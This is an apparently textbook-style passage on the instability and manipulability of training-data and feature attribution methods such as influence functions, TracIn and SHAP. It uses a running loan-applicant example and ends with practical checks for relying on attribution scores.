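Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting parameters and the order of the training data. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, changed one training choice at a time and compared each training example's scores for the same test input. Their networks were trained on 1,000 images to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and were at least 95% accurate. The table shows the average rank correlation between the scores from two such networks. The last column compares the average scores of 20 networks with those of 20 others.

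| Method | New starting parameters | New order of data | New batch size | Averages of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| TracIn, from saved stages | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Product of gradients | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

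K and Søgaard found that influence functions gave nearly unrelated rankings for networks that performed about equally well. They used the exact inverse Hessian, so the approximations common in larger networks did not cause the instability, but small changes in damping altered the scores a lot. The top of the ranking was somewhat steadier than the rest. The top tenths of two rankings shared 26% to 33% of their examples, compared with 10% expected by chance. Recurring outliers may explain this overlap.

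Leave-one-out retraining was about as unstable. Researchers often judge influence functions against it, but if its results change with every seed, even a perfect estimate for one network would look wrong when compared with another network's results.

Stable scores can still be inaccurate. K and Søgaard also added marked, mislabelled examples to the training data and checked whether the averaged scores ranked them as more influential than clean examples on marked test images. All the methods succeeded on handwritten digits, but only TracIn and the cosine of gradients succeeded on a similar dataset of handwritten letters. Representer points failed on the letters despite being highly stable. Influence functions succeeded on the digits even though their averaged rankings of individual examples were unrelated to one another. The scores can apparently identify a planted group with a strong shared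 effect even when their ranking of ordinary examples is mostly noise.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared the effect of each training example with the variation between runs. For each training image, they trained ten networks with it and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each. Small sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images gave 135,000 and 250,000 pairs of training and test images, respectively. For each pair, they calculated a p-value, the probability of an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true average were zero. The table shows the mean p-value over all pairs.

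| Images | What varied between runs | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Cosine of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Starting parameters | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.003 |
| Digits | Order of data | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting parameters | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Order of data | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

If no training image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5. A value of 0.69 suggests that this test isn't well calibrated, so the figures are better for comparing settings than for judging any one setting. Starting parameters caused more noise than the order of the data, and larger models were noisier than smaller ones. When only the order of the digit images varied, the mean p-value for leave-one-out retraining was 0.03 for a two-layer network, 0.37 for a three-layer network and 0.79 for a vision transformer.

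Nguyen and colleagues call the cosine of gradients overconfident because it had low p-values even where the effect of retraining was mostly noise. In the digits experiment with varying starting parameters, no method's average scores correlated with the average effects of leave-one-out retraining. Influence scores did correlate with the effect of one additional training step, which fits the view that they describe small changes to a finished model.

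In rare pairs of training and test images, the training image had a clear effect on the prediction for the test image, whatever the source of randomness. Such pairs appeared in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for them. Finding them requires retraining the model many times, which influence functions were supposed to avoid.

### What averaging over runs repairs

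Suppose the refused applicant's probability of repaying averages 82% when the lender trains with a certain borrower and 80% when it trains without him. Suppose also that chance in training makes her probability vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With ten runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

$$5\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{10}}\approx 2.2$$

The lender therefore couldn't tell the borrower's 2-point effect from zero. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error is 0.7, and the effect is fairly clear.

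More runs make the average more precise, but they don't make the borrower's effect more predictable in a single run. The difference between one run with him and one without him has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, leaving him out would lower the applicant's probability in about 61% of such comparisons and raise it in the other 39%. The averaged score describes his effect across all the models the lender might have trained, which is what distributional attribution measures, but the lender used only one of those models to refuse the applicant.

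The lender could close this gap by basing its decisions on the average probability from 20 networks. A borrower's effect on the decision score would then be the average of his effects on the 20 probabilities. This doesn't work for the loss, because the loss on an average probability differs from the average of the losses.

Averaging also can't remove an error that every run shares. If a method always overestimates the effect of mislabelled borrowers, the average over 100 networks will overestimate it too.

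### Worst-case bounds when the data change

Another year's borrowers would have been somewhat different even if the lender had trained in exactly the same way. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculate how far a score could move under such changes. They consider every training distribution within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the actual one. The distance, called the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For convex models such as logistic regression, they show that the score stays approximately within

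$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})\pm\varepsilon L$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can respond when training data move. The calculation includes changes in both the Hessian and the gradients.

The model that predicts one income for everyone shows where $L$ comes from. Its prediction is $\theta=40$, and the score of a training example with income $y_i$ is $-(\theta-y_{\text{test}})(\theta-y_i)$. The Hessian is always 1, so if we hold the incomes of the test person and the scored person fixed, changes in the data affect the score only through $\theta$. The rate of change is

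$$\frac{d\mathcal{I}}{d\theta}=-(\theta-y_{\text{test}})-(\theta-y_i)$$

For a test person who earns 50 thousand, the rate is +50 for the top earner and −10 for the person who earns 20 thousand. Moving the incomes by an average of 1 thousand can change the mean by at most 1 thousand. The top earner's score therefore stays within about 50 of −400, and the other person's within about 10 of +200. These intervals don't overlap, so changes of this size can't change the order of the two scores. If the incomes could move by an average of 12 thousand, the intervals would run from −1,000 to +200 and from +80 to +320, and the order would no longer be guaranteed.

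This approach is harder to apply to networks, where a small change in the data can lead training to a different minimum. Li, Li and Chen therefore use TRAK, an attribution method that treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values. They tested it on a ResNet-18 whose last layer they had trained on CIFAR-10. With ordinary distances between the network's features, they could guarantee the order of 0% of score pairs. Measuring distance relative to how much the features vary in the training data raised this to 68.7% and made their bound on the scores' sensitivity 76 times lower.

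The 0% shows only that this bound is too loose to rule out changes in the rankings, which might not occur. The 68.7% comes from measuring distance differently, and the scores themselves are unchanged. The new distance counts a shift in a direction where the data hardly vary as a large one, so the guarantee covers fewer such shifts. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes that would make the network learn different features, and it doesn't show that the scores match the effects of retraining.

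The analysis identifies which scores to distrust. The intervals are widest for test inputs unlike the training data, such as an applicant with an unusual combination of income and debts. They are also wide for unusual training examples. When Li, Li and Chen gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images, 94% of those images ranked in the top fifth on the paper's measure of instability.

### Deliberate distortion

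Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered test images so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference. The network still predicted the same class, but the feature attributions shifted greatly, often to parts of the image that a person would consider irrelevant.

Influence functions can also be vulnerable to small changes in the input. In one experiment, researchers trained the last layer of an image network on 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers, and the network classified 97.5% of new photographs correctly. Small changes to a test photograph could substantially change which training photographs ranked as most influential.

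This problem differs from inaccurate estimation. Influence scores are often accurate when only the last layer is trained, so they may have been about right for both versions of the photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the gradient changes direction abruptly where a network's decision boundary bends. If an applicant's form lies near such a bend, a trivial correction to her income could produce a very different list of borrowers.

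An attacker can also target the scores directly. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes realistic incentives for doing this and reports successful attacks on logistic regressions, some trained on image features and others on tables of personal data of the kind used in fairness research. The lender's classifier is also a logistic regression, so the strictly convex loss that makes its scores accurate would not protect them from manipulation.

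When several organisations train a model together, attribution can determine who gets paid. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* studied groups of ten participants that shared model updates but not their data. A central server assigned each participant a share of the credit using Shapley values rather than influence functions. In nine combinations of dataset and network, the researchers changed what the participant with the least credit contributed. That participant moved from last place to between second and seventh, and its share of the credit rose from 0–5.5% to 7.4–16.8%. The honest participants' credit also changed.

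The model's accuracy changed by between −4.4 and +7.1 percentage points and fell in six of the nine cases. Where accuracy rose, the manipulator may have earned some of the extra credit by the measure's own standard. A common defence that filters out unusual contributions identified the manipulator less often than random guessing would. Leave-one-out scores for whole participants were also vulnerable to manipulation. So good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee fair credit.

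### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Suppose all of a lender's past borrowers with low incomes had missed payments, and none of the others had. A model that used only income and a model that used only missed payments could make the same prediction for every one of these borrowers. Their feature attributions would have nothing in common, but each would correctly describe its own model.

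*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (B, 2026) measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. It trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, including ones on credit, health and criminal justice, then compared their SHAP scores for individuals on whom all five models agreed. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' feature scores was below 0.5. In 76.8%, the models differed on at least one of the three most important features.

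The type of model made a large difference. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and the average, so the score for income can't depend on the size of the loan, as it can in a tree-based model. For defendants whom both kinds of model classified as likely to reoffend, the most important feature was prior convictions in a tree-based model and age in the logistic regression.

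B also compared models of the same type, this time including neural networks:

| Models compared | Share of comparisons with a correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural | 48.8% |

Explanations from two neural networks disagreed almost as often as explanations from models of different types, which B attributes to chance in training. B's central argument is that the type of model causes the disagreement, partly because two tree-based models with different seeds had identical explanations. But by default, the software for these models normally uses no random sampling, so the two models may have been identical. The models in the study were also only roughly equal in accuracy, with averages from 79% for the logistic regression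 to 83% for the best tree-based model. They agreed on an individual's class but not necessarily on its probability.

The study covers feature attributions, not influence scores. The gap between types of model shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 when B used LIME instead of SHAP, so the size of the disagreement depends on the attribution method. The closest evidence for influence functions is that equally good networks trained with different seeds rank training examples in almost unrelated ways.

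B suggests calculating the average correlation between the explanations from several models that make the same prediction for an individual. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, the fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. B chose these thresholds using the same datasets, so they may work less well on other datasets. A low average doesn't make any single explanation wrong. The lender should explain this model if the applicant wants to know why it refused her. But if she wants to know whether anything about her justifies a refusal, it is relevant that the explanation for an equally good model would have been different.

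### Checks before relying on a score

The lender can train the model at least five times, with different starting parameters and a different data order each time, and compute the scores for each run. It should then measure how much the applicant's lists overlap between runs and compare that with the overlap expected by chance. If her list differs more between runs than it does from her neighbour's, it contains little information about her. Agreement between runs is not enough to validate the scores, because the cosine of gradients can be stable even where the true effect is noise.

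*Vary the damping.* Damping can change the sign of a score as well as its size. Suppose the gradients of a borrower and an applicant have a product of +1 in a direction with a curvature of 0.25, and −0.05 in a direction with a curvature of 0.005. With a damping of $\lambda$, the score is

$$-\left(\frac{1}{0.25+\lambda}-\frac{0.05}{0.005+\lambda}\right)$$

With a damping of 0.001, which Basu and colleagues used on Iris, the score is +4.3 and the borrower is harmful. With 0.01, which Koh and Liang used, the score is −0.5 and he is helpful. The lender should try a wide range of values, for example from a tenth to ten times its usual setting. If the sign changes, the lender can't call the borrower helpful or harmful without stating the damping. The change doesn't show which value is right, because damping is part of what the score measures in a network.

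*Removing the top group and retraining* is the only one of these checks that compares the scores with what happens in training. Removing one borrower usually changes the prediction too little to measure, so the lender should remove a group, such as the 50 or 500 most helpful borrowers, and retrain from scratch with several seeds. For comparison, it should also remove equally large groups of random borrowers with the same labels, and groups that rank highly for other applicants with the same predicted class. If all these removals change the applicant's probability by the same amount, her list isn't specific to her. If removing her own list has a larger effect, that is evidence that the group as a whole matters to her prediction, but not that each borrower in it is ranked correctly.

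*Checking whether signs persist.* The lender first has to check that all the scores use the same sign convention, since some papers, such as *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025), give helpful examples positive scores. The lender can then count how often each borrower's score keeps its sign across seeds and damping values. Some signs will persist by chance. If the signs were random, the probability that a borrower's score had the same sign in five independent runs would be $2\times(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 16. That would be about 63 of 1,000 borrowers, or about two with ten runs. The lender should also remove the most harmful group and retrain, which should lower the applicant's loss if the signs are right. Han and colleagues' tests on text suggest that this is the harder prediction to confirm, since removing examples that supposedly opposed a prediction made little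 difference.
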